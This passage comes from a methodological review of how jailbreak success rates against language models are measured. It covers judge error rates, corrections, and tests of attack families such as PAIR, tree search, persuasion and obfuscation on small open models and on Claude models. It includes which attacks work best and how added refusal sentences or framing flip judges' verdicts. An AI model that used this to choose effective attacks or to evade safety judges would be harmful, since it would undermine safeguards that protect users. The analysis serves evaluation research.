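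A prompted language model is an ordinary chat model given grading instructions. JailbreakBench uses its model to give one overall verdict. StrongREJECT's grader gives the separate ratings described earlier. JADES, from 2025, splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each.

A panel combines several judges. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), for instance, counts an attack as successful only if at least four of five models agree. Maple and colleagues use an ensemble that first detects refusals, then decodes any encoded text, and finally scores whether the reply presents the harm as acceptable and whether it gives actionable help. For most hazards, the top score on either scale makes the reply a violation.

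### How a judge's errors change the ASR

Four terms describe how well a judge does:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of genuinely successful attacks that the judge marks as successes. Recall is another name for it.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge marks as successes.
- Precision is the share of the judge's "successes" that are genuine.
- Accuracy is the share of all its verdicts that are right.

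When each request gets one attempt, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the judge's errors affect the result as follows:

expected ASR = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05. Of 1,000 replies, 20 give harmful help, and the judge flags 19 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless replies. The reported ASR is 68 in 1,000, or 6.8%, more than three times the true rate. The judge labels 95% of the replies correctly, but its precision is only 28%.

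Most of the flagged replies here are false positives because nearly all the replies are harmless. If the developer then fixed the weakness completely, the reported ASR would fall only from 6.8% to 5%.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of how a judge can create a false difference between models. Attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the reported ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge flags more replies from the second system, both when the attack succeeded (90% versus 76%) and when it failed (30% versus 16%).

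Judges' accuracy also varies between real target models. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that both their judges often misclassified one type of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as a jailbreak, an error that was rare with other models. On *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, the classifier Llama Guard matched human judgments on 77% to 93% of replies, depending on the target model.

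Different judges can also give very different absolute success rates. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports per-attempt rates of 4.4%, 0.3% and 0.12% for the same Best-of-N replies, using three sets of labels from two judges.

### Empty jailbreaks

Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT after trying to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. The attack's developers had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 and shown a reply that appeared to begin giving bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues ran the attack and read the full replies, most were vacuous or incoherent, and the bomb-making reply contained nothing actionable.

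To find out how common such empty jailbreaks were, the team hired five people to rate 1,361 replies from four models attacked with 17 jailbreak methods. One of the models, Dolphin, had been trained not to refuse, and was included so that the set would contain many harmful answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overestimated harm by 0.48 on average, and the judge from the original PAIR paper by 0.15. The average scores from HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's grader were within about 0.01 of the human average. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, phrase matching's ranking of the methods had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank less effective attacks higher.

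Souly and colleagues suggest that many jailbreaks make the model less capable while getting it to comply. They tested this by running 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, where differences in the answers should reflect ability rather than willingness. The attacks that most often got other models to comply tended to produce worse answers from Dolphin and to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. A judge that only checks for refusals misses this loss. The effect may be smaller now. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

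### The "coin flip" audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated judges do little better than chance when assessing replies to attacks, although StrongREJECT and HarmBench had made them look fairly reliable.

Schwinn and colleagues sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used direct requests, PAIR, Best-of-N, the GCG suffix search, and a version of GCG that optimises its suffixes against a judge's scores. People rated the replies from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of four automated judges: HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge.

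The paper's team labelled 2,370 replies itself and paid for labels on another 4,272, which makes 6,642, though one passage gives the total as 6,442. The paper also lists 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, which doesn't match the counts. The percentages were probably swapped, because the paper also reports that replies became rarer as the harm rating rose.

The main comparison used 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. HarmBench's classifier scored 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to direct requests and 58% on those of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The average over all the judges is given as 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption. Moving the threshold at which a judge calls a reply harmful didn't help. On Llama's replies, JailJudge gave a random harmful reply a higher score than a random harmless one only 48% to 64% of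 the time, depending on the attack.

These errors affect Best-of-N most because it makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. Schwinn and colleagues corrected each attack's ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In the paper's opening example, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it.

The four judges were also often wrong about the same replies. On some requests they were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the human raters. The team measured each judge's accuracy on the replies that the other three had all got wrong. If the errors were independent, its accuracy should have stayed about the same. For three of the judges, it fell from 51–59% to 17–30%.

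### How far the audit's result applies

The evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title. Before anyone labelled a reply, the team ran StrongREJECT's fine-tuned grader on all the attack outputs and kept only those it flagged as harmful. This filter was reasonable because most attempts end in an obvious refusal, and labelling thousands of those would have used up the budget, but it also removed the easy cases. That grader had already misjudged every harmless reply left in the set, and other judges probably share some of its weaknesses.

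For example, suppose a test produces 1,000 replies, and a judge correctly marks 900 plain refusals as harmless but is right about only 55% of the other 100. Its accuracy is 95.5% on the whole test and 55% on the hard cases. The lower figure matters more for an ASR, because the reported successes all come from those 100 replies, but it doesn't mean that the judge's verdicts overall are no better than chance. The audit also can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT's grader missed, because nobody labelled the replies that the grader marked as harmless.

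The human labels also measured willingness to comply rather than whether the content would work. Malicious code that wouldn't run could count as harmful, and so could a partial answer with heavy caveats. A judge that requires specific, usable help would not count some of these replies as harmful, and would be marked wrong for applying a stricter definition. Some of the measured error therefore comes from different definitions of a jailbreak.

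### The same classifier on unfiltered replies

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the same HarmBench classifier on 596 replies, each labeled by three people, that HarmBench's developers had collected to validate it. The classifier was right 90% of the time. Much of the difference from the audit probably comes from how the replies were chosen, though the classifier may also have had an advantage on replies collected to validate it.

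Gao compared it with three small chat models instructed to grade the replies. Gao's figures imply that people considered 270 of the 596 replies harmful, which makes it possible to calculate the ASR each judge would have reported.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
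| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

A reader could conclude from the same replies that the attacks nearly always fail or that they work more than half the time. The chat models rarely flagged a harmless reply but missed many harmful ones. Gao ran compressed versions of them and didn't tune the grading prompt, so larger models with better instructions should do better.

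Gao then tested whether harmless framing could change a correct verdict. Gao took the harmful replies each judge had caught and added a refusal sentence, friendly remarks, an educational purpose or a fictional setting, leaving the original text unchanged. At least one addition reversed the chat models' verdicts on 57% to 100% of replies, though the 100% comes from only 16 replies. The refusal sentence alone reversed 39% to 88%. The additions reversed only 3.4% of the classifier's verdicts, but with access to its weights Gao found suffixes that reversed 21 of 30 correct verdicts.

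Two people then checked 80 of the reversed replies. They disagreed on five, and after Gao resolved these, all 80 still counted as harmful. In two of the five, the refusal sentence had also misled the human annotator. This weakness could affect ordinary tests, because models sometimes apologise and then answer anyway. A judge that overweights the apology would make such a model look safer than it is.

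### Error rates in two current benchmarks

Timm and colleagues, who produced FAR.AI's security leaderboard, designed their judge to avoid false positives. A reply counts as a jailbreak only if it complies, stays on the attacker's topic and contains enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. On 600 human-labelled replies, the judge matched the human label 89.0% of the time. It counted 2.3% of failed attacks as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of successful ones, so the leaderboard probably undercounts jailbreaks.

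The human labels needed correcting too. When the team relabelled the 84 disputed replies without seeing the earlier verdicts, it changed 18 of the human labels. Agreement rose from 86% to 89%, but it could not have fallen, because the team rechecked only disagreements. After the relabelling, a random sample of 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no jailbreaks, so the check can't estimate how often the judge would miss one from these models.

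Maple and colleagues made the opposite choice and tuned their judge to miss as few violations as possible. On their human-labelled replies, it missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe replies. These error rates can't apply to the benchmark, because at that rate the judge would flag 37.9% of replies as unsafe even if the models were perfectly safe, and the benchmark's unsafe rate under attack was 18.65%.

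The labelled replies came from only 15 base requests and didn't cover two of the final attacks. The benchmark may also have contained more plain refusals, which are easier to judge. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise but consider the judge stable enough for relative grades. They accept that its errors may vary between systems and attacks, which is the problem in the example with 0.46 and 0.60.

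### Correcting the reported rate

Schwinn et al. and Gao both recommend multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. On Gao's replies, this lowers the classifier's rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. It makes Qwen2.5-7B's rate slightly less accurate, because that judge already reports far too few successes. Dividing by recall as well would fix this, but testers can't estimate recall from a sample of only flagged replies.

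Multiplying a best-of-*N* rate by the judge's precision can also overcorrect it, because this treats each broken request as if it had only one flagged reply. If the precision is 30% and errors are independent, one flagged reply has a 30% chance of being genuine, but with ten there is a 97% chance that at least one is. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. The chance would probably rise more slowly in practice, since a judge that misclassifies one reply may misclassify similar ones.

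A fuller correction reverses the formula for expected ASR. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from the statistics of imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the earlier example, this gives (0.068 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 2%, the true rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to adjust the pass mark. To check that the true rate is below 2%, a tester using that judge would check that the reported rate is below 6.8%. In both cases, the tester estimates the judge's TPR and FPR from a small set of human labels.

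The correction fails if those error rates come from different kinds of replies. With the MLCommons figures, it gives an impossible true unsafe rate of −42%. It also becomes unstable with a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites the result that the estimate's variance grows with 1/*J*², where *J* is TPR minus FPR. A judge near chance has a *J* near zero, so the correction cannot produce a reliable ASR from its verdicts.

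Low true rates are hard to measure even with a good judge. If a tester estimated the judge's 5% false positive rate from 200 harmless replies, the estimate's standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the true rate of 2%. For well-protected models, having people read every flagged reply would usually be simpler.

### Labelling replies from the test itself

Researchers who label a sample of their own study's replies don't have to borrow a judge's error rates from other studies. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, had one person label 250 replies, with extra ones from near the judge's threshold, where mistakes were most likely. The judge agreed with that person on only 80% of this deliberately difficult sample. The researchers then weighted the results to represent all the replies. The human labels shifted the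 ASRs by between −3.4 and +7.2 percentage points but didn't reverse any of the main comparisons, so the judge was good enough for that study's purpose.

### Panels and better judges

A panel removes mistakes that its members don't share, but there is evidence that they share many. Schwinn and colleagues concluded that combining judges was not enough. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on general language tasks and found 51 items that all nine got wrong. On 22 of those, fewer than half of the human annotators had supported the official answer, so some of the "errors" may reflect ambiguous questions. Requiring four votes out of five should still reduce false positives, but miss more real jailbreaks.

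Better evidence supports changing how a judge reaches its verdict. Mu compared six judges against two sets of human labels, using the same 27-billion-parameter chat model for the five judges that needed one. On a set of 400 replies that included refusals, JADES matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT's grader 89.5% and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, scored lowest on a combined measure of precision and recall.

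The order was much the same on 330 replies from GPT-4o mini that excluded refusals. JADES was right on 95.2% of them, which suggests that removing the easy refusals doesn't by itself reduce every judge to chance. JailbreakBench's judge was right on 85.5%, but more than a third of the replies it flagged were harmless. Only 73 of the 330 were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 78%. Each set came from a team that had also built one of the six judges, but JADES came first on both sets, including the rival team's.

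*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) also finds that a plain grading prompt is unreliable. On StrongREJECT's human-labelled replies, the prompt's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.07 to 0.58 depending on which model did the grading. A more elaborate procedure was much steadier with the same models, scoring between 0.61 and 0.69, but still fell far short of the maximum of 1.

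### Choosing requests that are easier to judge

Schwinn and colleagues also propose keeping only requests on which judges do well. Their ReliableBench retains 41 of the 100 requests, which raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%. Some of this gain is automatic, because they chose the requests using the same accuracy scores. They found that the improvement held across different models and attacks, but a test on new replies would be more convincing. A shorter list could leave out the harms that are hardest to recognise, such as subtle propaganda, and an ASR based on it would be a poor measure of how well a model resists those requests.

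## Tests of small open-weight models

Anyone with a decent desktop computer can download a small open-weight model and attack it as often as they like, without usage fees or the risk of a ban. Many comparisons of attack families therefore use models with between 1 and about 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, November 2026) compared five families on seven such models. Its headline figures change a great deal with the definition of success, and it reports enough of the alternatives to show by how much.

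### Five attack families on seven models

The models came from five developers and had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Niloy and Rahaman gave each model 50 direct requests and 50 prompts from each of four static attack families: role-play, hypothetical framing, instruction override and obfuscation. They sampled one reply to each of the 250 prompts, so the results are single-attempt rates.

The main judge was Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model that was also one of the seven under test. It labelled a reply harmful if it gave usable harmful content, and partial if the content was incomplete or came with heavy caveats. The other two labels were refusal and confused, the latter for replies in which the model had failed to understand or decode the request. Niloy and Rahaman counted both harmful and partial replies as successes, which gave these rates:

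| Model | Direct | Role-play | Hypothetical | Override | Obfuscation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 62% | 94% | 36% | 72% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 2% | 82% | 6% | 60% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 6% | 66% | 8% | 62% | 29.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0% | 14% | 56% | 4% | 56% | 26.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 0% | 6% | 32% | 0% | 62% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 6% | 26% | 0% | 60% | 18.4% |
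| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 2% | 18% | 2% | 64% | 17.2% |
| All models | 7.7% | 14.0% | 53.4% | 8.0% | 62.3% | 29.1% |

Six of the seven models answered at most 4% of the direct requests. Mistral-7B answered 46%, so an attack on it had much less resistance to overcome. Instruction overrides succeeded about as rarely as direct requests, and less often than direct requests on Mistral-7B. The models differed most under hypothetical framing, answering between 18% and 94% of requests.

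The overall success rates depend on the mix of attacks. Of the 43 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, 32 used obfuscation, and excluding that family would lower the success rate against the model from 17.2% to 5.5%. The rate against Mistral-7B would fall only slightly, from 62.0% to 59.5%.

The rates for each family may reflect the requests as well as the attacks. The 50 prompts in each family cover a similar range of harms, but Niloy and Rahaman don't say they are the same 50 base requests in different forms. If the hypothetical prompts contained milder requests, hypothetical framing would look more effective than it is.

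### Partial answers and missed refusals

The published percentages imply that the judge labelled 45 of the 1,750 replies harmful and 464 partial. The overall rate of 29.1% includes both, and the harmful replies alone make up 2.6%. Mistral-7B produced 22 of the 45 harmful replies. About 25 of the 45 were responses to obfuscated prompts, but only 7.1% of all replies to those prompts were harmful. Across the other four attack families, about 1.4% of replies were fully harmful.

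A partial answer can help an attacker, so the broader rule is defensible. However, Niloy and Rahaman acknowledge that they chose it after seeing the judge's results, and a rule chosen in advance would be more convincing.

They also scored the replies with a second judge, which counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list or was shorter than 50 characters, and as a successful attack otherwise. By this measure, the attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 40.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, which would suggest that Meta's newer model was much less safe. With Phi-4 as judge, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

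Most of the 24-percentage-point gap between the two models came from punctuation. The phrase list used straight apostrophes, but some models' refusals used curly ones, which a computer treats as different characters. At least 80 of the 472 successes this judge recorded were refusals of this kind, 49 of them from Llama-3.1-8B. Removing those 49 lowers that model's rate from 40.8% to 21.2% and the gap by about 20 points. The length rule probably explains some of the rest, since any garbled attempt to decode a message counted as a success if it ran past 50 characters.

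The same fault appeared in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, where curly apostrophes affected 134 records from OpenAI's o3 model. Converting them to straight apostrophes before matching fixed the problem.

The two judges disagree in the other direction on Mistral-7B's replies to direct requests. Phi-4 counted 46% as successes, and the phrase list counted only 16%. At least 15 of the 23 replies that Phi-4 counted as successes must therefore have contained a refusal phrase or been very short. Some may have been real answers with disclaimers, and others may have been refusals that Phi-4 misclassified.

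Each judge's accuracy is unknown because there is no proper set of human labels. A preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower harm rates than Phi-4 did, so the 29.1% is probably too high, and Niloy and Rahaman call their headline result provisional. Phi-4 was also given only the first 500 characters of each reply, because the researchers hadn't stored the rest. It would have missed harmful details that came after a long warning, and it could have overrated the harm in a reply that began confidently but never gave any useful details.

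### Disguised requests that small models can't read

The obfuscation result is the least convincing of the five. The obfuscation attacks include Base64, ROT13 (a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places), letters replaced by numbers, pig Latin, separated characters and foreign languages. Small models often can't decode such messages, so a high success rate is surprising.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) dropped ROT13 from its results because none of the models in the study could decode it. Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64 either. Niloy and Rahaman recorded a 60% success rate for obfuscation on the same model.

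*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average success rate of 1.3% for Base64, ROT13 and vowel removal on five ordinary safety-trained models, two of which are also in the table above. The three attacks succeeded 0%, 0% and 9.0% of the time on Llama-3-8B, and 0.5%, 0% and 1.0% of the time on Gemma2-9B. Niloy and Rahaman's rates for obfuscation on the same two models were much higher, at 64% and 56%.

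Part of the difference could come from the attacks themselves, since number-for-letter spelling and foreign languages are easier to read than a cipher. But the obfuscation rates are also oddly similar across the seven models, from 56% to 72%, while the same models differ by 76 percentage points on hypothetical framing. One possible explanation is that Phi-4 labelled many replies partial because they looked strange, even though they contained nothing harmful.

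*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench. One attack translated each request into four languages that are rare in training data, then translated the replies back into English. Its success rate was 96.0%, the highest of the eight, when measured by phrase matching, but only 2.7%, the lowest, when a language model graded the replies using StrongREJECT's instructions.

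Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it. The team hadn't validated its language-model judge against human labels either, so the 2.7% figure is uncertain, but those 31 replies show that phrase matching was badly wrong.

### How much chance affects the results

A small test can also mislead because of which prompts it happens to include and which replies the model happens to give. The usual 95% interval for a success rate *p* measured on *n* prompts is approximately

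*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For Llama-3-8B's overall rate, *p* is 0.172 and *n* is 250, which gives an interval of 17.2% ± 4.7 points (about 12.5% to 21.9%). Llama-3.1-8B's interval is 13.6% to 23.2%, so the test doesn't establish which of the two is safer. Mistral-7B's interval is 56% to 68%, far from those of all the other models.

Each family has only 50 prompts per model, so its rates are less precise. Llama-3-8B's 64% on obfuscation has an interval of roughly 51% to 77%. The formula also treats the prompts as independent, but prompts built from similar templates give less information than independent ones would. It doesn't account for the judge's errors or the choice of success rule. If only fully harmful replies count, Llama-3-8B's overall rate is 1.6%, far outside the interval.

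The same limits apply to comparisons by size. Niloy and Rahaman found a rank correlation of −0.64 between parameter count and attack success rate across seven models, so larger models tended to resist better. If size and success rate were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still occur about 12% of the time (*p* = 0.12). They report that size does not predict robustness, but seven models are too few to show that. With so few, the correlation would have had to reach about −0.79 to be statistically significant.

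Nguyen and colleagues also measured the effect of repeating a request. In their main test, Llama 2 7B answered none of the 50 unmodified requests, according to the language-model judge. The team then collected 100 replies to each request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software it used. The judge counted half of the requests as answered, although some of the replies collected were incoherent or unrelated. The resampling experiments described earlier showed the same effect, but at a very high temperature.

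Chance in the training of the model itself has received less attention. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 different collections of text. Each collection had three models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. They then sampled 20 replies to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of the resulting 150 models.

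Nearly the same prompts jailbroke two safety-trained copies of the same pretrained model. Across prompts, the attack success rates for the two copies had a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models pretrained separately on the same text and 0.779 for models pretrained on different text. The most effective of 91 attack templates against one model was also the most effective against its copy in 67% of cases, but in only 27% when the second model was pretrained separately on the same text.

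A developer could retrain a model with only the random seed changed and find that a different jailbreak worked best. An average over 50 prompts should be steadier than a ranking of single templates, but small differences between jailbreak families on a given model may still reflect chance variation in its pretraining. The overall rate at which jailbreaks succeeded on a model was more predictable. The choice of training text explained 49% of the variation in that rate, though this estimate is rough.

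This study did have human labels. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four models without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's labels. Their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their labels confirmed that copies of the same pretrained model were more alike. The difference in correlation was 0.156 with the human labels and 0.203 with the automated judge's. The researchers labelled only whether the model had refused, so the study doesn't measure how harmful the other replies were.

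### Smaller models and prompts from the internet

Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested ten models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They collected prompts from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and earlier research and wrote some themselves. They gave all ten models 94 prompts that they call prompt injections, including role-play, instruction overrides and long multi-step requests. They also gave six of the models 73 jailbreak prompts, many of them long and complex.

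The paper describes its evaluation as human judgement, but a language model judge labelled most of the replies. People checked a subset, corrected errors and used the corrections to improve the judge's instructions. The paper doesn't report how often the people and the judge agreed.

The table shows the six models that took both tests. The last column leaves out prompts for which the model never finished a reply.

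| Model | Prompt injections | Jailbreaks, all 73 prompts | Jailbreaks, completed replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.8% | 67% | 92% (49 of 53) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 49% | 69% (36 of 52) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 71.3% | 11% | 15% (8 of 55) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9% | 10% | 17% (7 of 42) |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 34.0% | 1% | 2% (1 of 55) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 0% | none completed |

Qwen3 1.7B had the worst result on the first set of prompts and a fairly good one on the second, while Llama 3.2 3B did the reverse. Jaiswal and colleagues calculate their rates from all 73 prompts, so they count a timeout as a failed attack. Between a quarter and two-fifths of the prompts timed out for the five models that completed any replies. Qwen3 4B scored zero because it completed none, so the test did not measure its safety.

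The four models missing from the table also scored 0% on the first set. One of them was Mistral 7B, although a Mistral model of the same size was by far the most vulnerable in Niloy and Rahaman's test. Jaiswal and colleagues report that Mistral and Phi-3 often returned empty replies, and suggest that an internal safety mechanism stopped them before they wrote anything. Downloaded models don't normally have such a mechanism, and the team had trouble with timeouts and interrupted runs in the later tests, so a technical fault seems at least as likely to explain the empty replies.

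Like Niloy and Rahaman, Jaiswal and colleagues found that models of similar size gave very different results on the same prompts, and that parameter count alone didn't determine how they ranked. They also found that prompts from one jailbreak website succeeded 50% of the time, while those from one Reddit forum never did. An attack family's success rate can therefore depend on which examples the researchers picked. Niloy and Rahaman's role-play prompts used well-known personas that developers have had years to train models against, which may help explain the low 14.0% success rate.

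In the MLCommons benchmark, the attack families rank in almost the reverse order. Maple and colleagues found the highest unsafe rates for role-play and templates (35.7%) and for attacks that ask for the answer inside a structured format (32.8%). The rates for encoding, instruction overrides and small wording changes were between 12.0% and 14.9%. They had tried several versions of each attack on three models and kept the most effective ones, so their role-play prompts may have been stronger. They suggest that the encoding rates may be low because some models couldn't decode the prompts.

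The benchmark can't be used to check hypothetical framing, because its judge couldn't score the corresponding attack properly. Its rates are also averages across eight systems, only three of which are in its smaller size class. Those three became much less safe under attack, with a Resilience Gap of about 21 percentage points, nearly three times the average for all eight.

The human labels behind that benchmark's judge cover 859 replies. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 and agreed closely on which were unsafe (reliability 0.88), and a single reviewer labelled the rest. This is more human checking than Niloy and Rahaman did, but the judge's high false positive rate still makes the ranking of the model families uncertain.

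### Reminders, filters and reviewers

Niloy and Rahaman also tried four defences on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with ten obfuscation and ten role-play prompts for each model. The most effective defence was a self-reminder, a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests however the user presents them. It reduced successful attacks from 10 of 20 to 2 on Mistral-7B and from 9 to 1 on Llama-3.1-8B.

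These numbers come from the phrase-matching judge, which missed curly apostrophes. A reminder may change how a model words its refusals as well as how often it refuses, and this judge can't separate the two effects. Niloy and Rahaman didn't measure how often the reminder made the models refuse harmless requests, so part of the improvement could come from models refusing too much in general.

The other three defences blocked none of the ten harmless prompts they were tested on. This is weak evidence that they rarely block harmless requests, because a filter that blocked one in five would still have an 11% chance of letting all ten through. Against the attacks, a keyword filter reduced successes only modestly, and a filter for unusual-looking text had no effect. Having the model paraphrase each prompt first cut successes on Llama-3.1-8B from 9 to 1, but on Mistral-7B they rose from 10 to 12,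 a difference too small to mean much.

A safety-focused system prompt was less dependable in Jaiswal and colleagues' tests. It brought the rate of harmful replies close to zero on two of the smallest models, but Llama 3.2 3B still gave harmful replies to about 39% of the prompts. Their best defence had DeepSeek-R1 review each reply before the user saw it. This is a safeguard filter, although they call it self-defence and describe it as intrinsic to the model. It reduced the rate to zero on two models and to about 9.5% on Llama 3.2 1B.

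The paper credits the defences with large reductions in successful attacks, but this part of the study used a new, harder set of 74 prompts and never tested it without a defence. The results can therefore be used to rank the five defences against each other, but not to work out how many attacks each one stopped.

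## Four attack families against three Claude models

The tests of small models mostly relied on a few hundred prompts and a single weak judge. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Nicola Franco (2026) ran similar attacks on three much larger Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests and a panel of five judges. Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) in Turin.

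Fable 5 resisted the attacks best, and its successor, Fable 5.1, resisted them worst. However, 44% of the attempts on Fable 5 got an empty reply, which can't be harmful. How much of Fable 5's resistance came from the model itself depends on what caused those empty replies.

### The requests and the attacks

The requests fall into ten categories, including fraud, cybersecurity, misinformation and child safety. Franco divides these into 55 subcategories, each with between 28 and 599 requests. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the attack prompts, so it never refused to write one. This avoids a problem in *ADVERSA* (2026), a small multi-turn test. Its attacker model refused to write anything for three of the ten possible attack turns against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made Gemini look more resistant than it was.

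Franco used four families of attack:

- Tree search (TAP) ran for up to three rounds. It wrote three variations of each surviving prompt and kept the best four, which allows up to 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 prompts per request.
- PAIR ran eight parallel streams of up to 12 rounds each, or 96 prompts at most.
- Persuasion rewrote the request once, for example by claiming authority, and got no feedback from the target.
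- Static transformations changed the request in one of six fixed ways, such as encoding it, splitting it up or wrapping it in a role-play persona.

A whole tree search or PAIR run counts as one attempt, while each static transformation counts separately, so the rates for the four families measure quite different things. The persuasion rate is a one-shot rate, while the tree search rate is closer to a best-of-24 rate with feedback.

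### Five judges of uneven strictness

Franco judged the replies in two stages. During an attack, a quick scoring model rated each reply, and the search used these scores to choose its next prompts. Afterwards, five judge models from five companies examined the replies that the scoring model had flagged. A reply counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five judged it harmful.

The panel rejected a large share of the flagged replies. On Opus 4.8, it confirmed 54.4% of those from tree search and 55.2% of those from persuasion, but only 15.5% of those from PAIR. If Franco had relied on the scoring model alone, PAIR's success count on Opus 4.8 would have been more than six times as high.

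The judges differed widely in how often they called a flagged reply harmful:

| Judge | Share of 6,840 flagged replies judged harmful |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 66.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.0% |

The first four judges agreed with one another on 81% to 89% of replies, but Gemini agreed with them on only 53% to 59%. Gemini rarely voted "harmful", so a reply usually needed the votes of all four other judges to meet the four-out-of-five rule.

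An earlier panel had the opposite problem. Franco's first version of the study, from June 2026, used a majority vote of three judges. One judge confirmed 99% to 100% of flagged replies, so a reply needed only one vote from the other two. When the five-judge panel replaced this panel, with the attacks unchanged, the tree-search rate fell from 11.51% to 8.52% on Opus 4.8 and from 6.10% to 5.02% on Fable 5. For child safety requests on Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 27.6% to 18.6%.

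The judges on both panels saw only replies that the scoring model had flagged, so they could not find jailbreaks it had missed. Franco therefore treats the rates as lower bounds, though the panel may also have confirmed some replies that a person would reject.

### Success rates by attack

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (partial) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
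| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static transformations | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The static transformations almost never worked, with 80 successes in 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8. Part of the contrast with tree search comes from counting these successes per attempt rather than per request. But even if each success came from a different request, the six transformations together would have succeeded on only about 1% of requests, against 8.5% for tree search.

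Franco concludes that obfuscation alone no longer works against frontier models. The data support this for two Claude models and these six transformations used one at a time. They don't cover combinations, which can work against a model that resists each transformation on its own.

The most surprising result is that a single persuasive prompt succeeded nearly as often on Fable 5.1 as tree search, which used up to 24 prompts with feedback on each. Tree search succeeded almost three times as often as persuasion on Opus 4.8 and twelve times as often on Fable 5.

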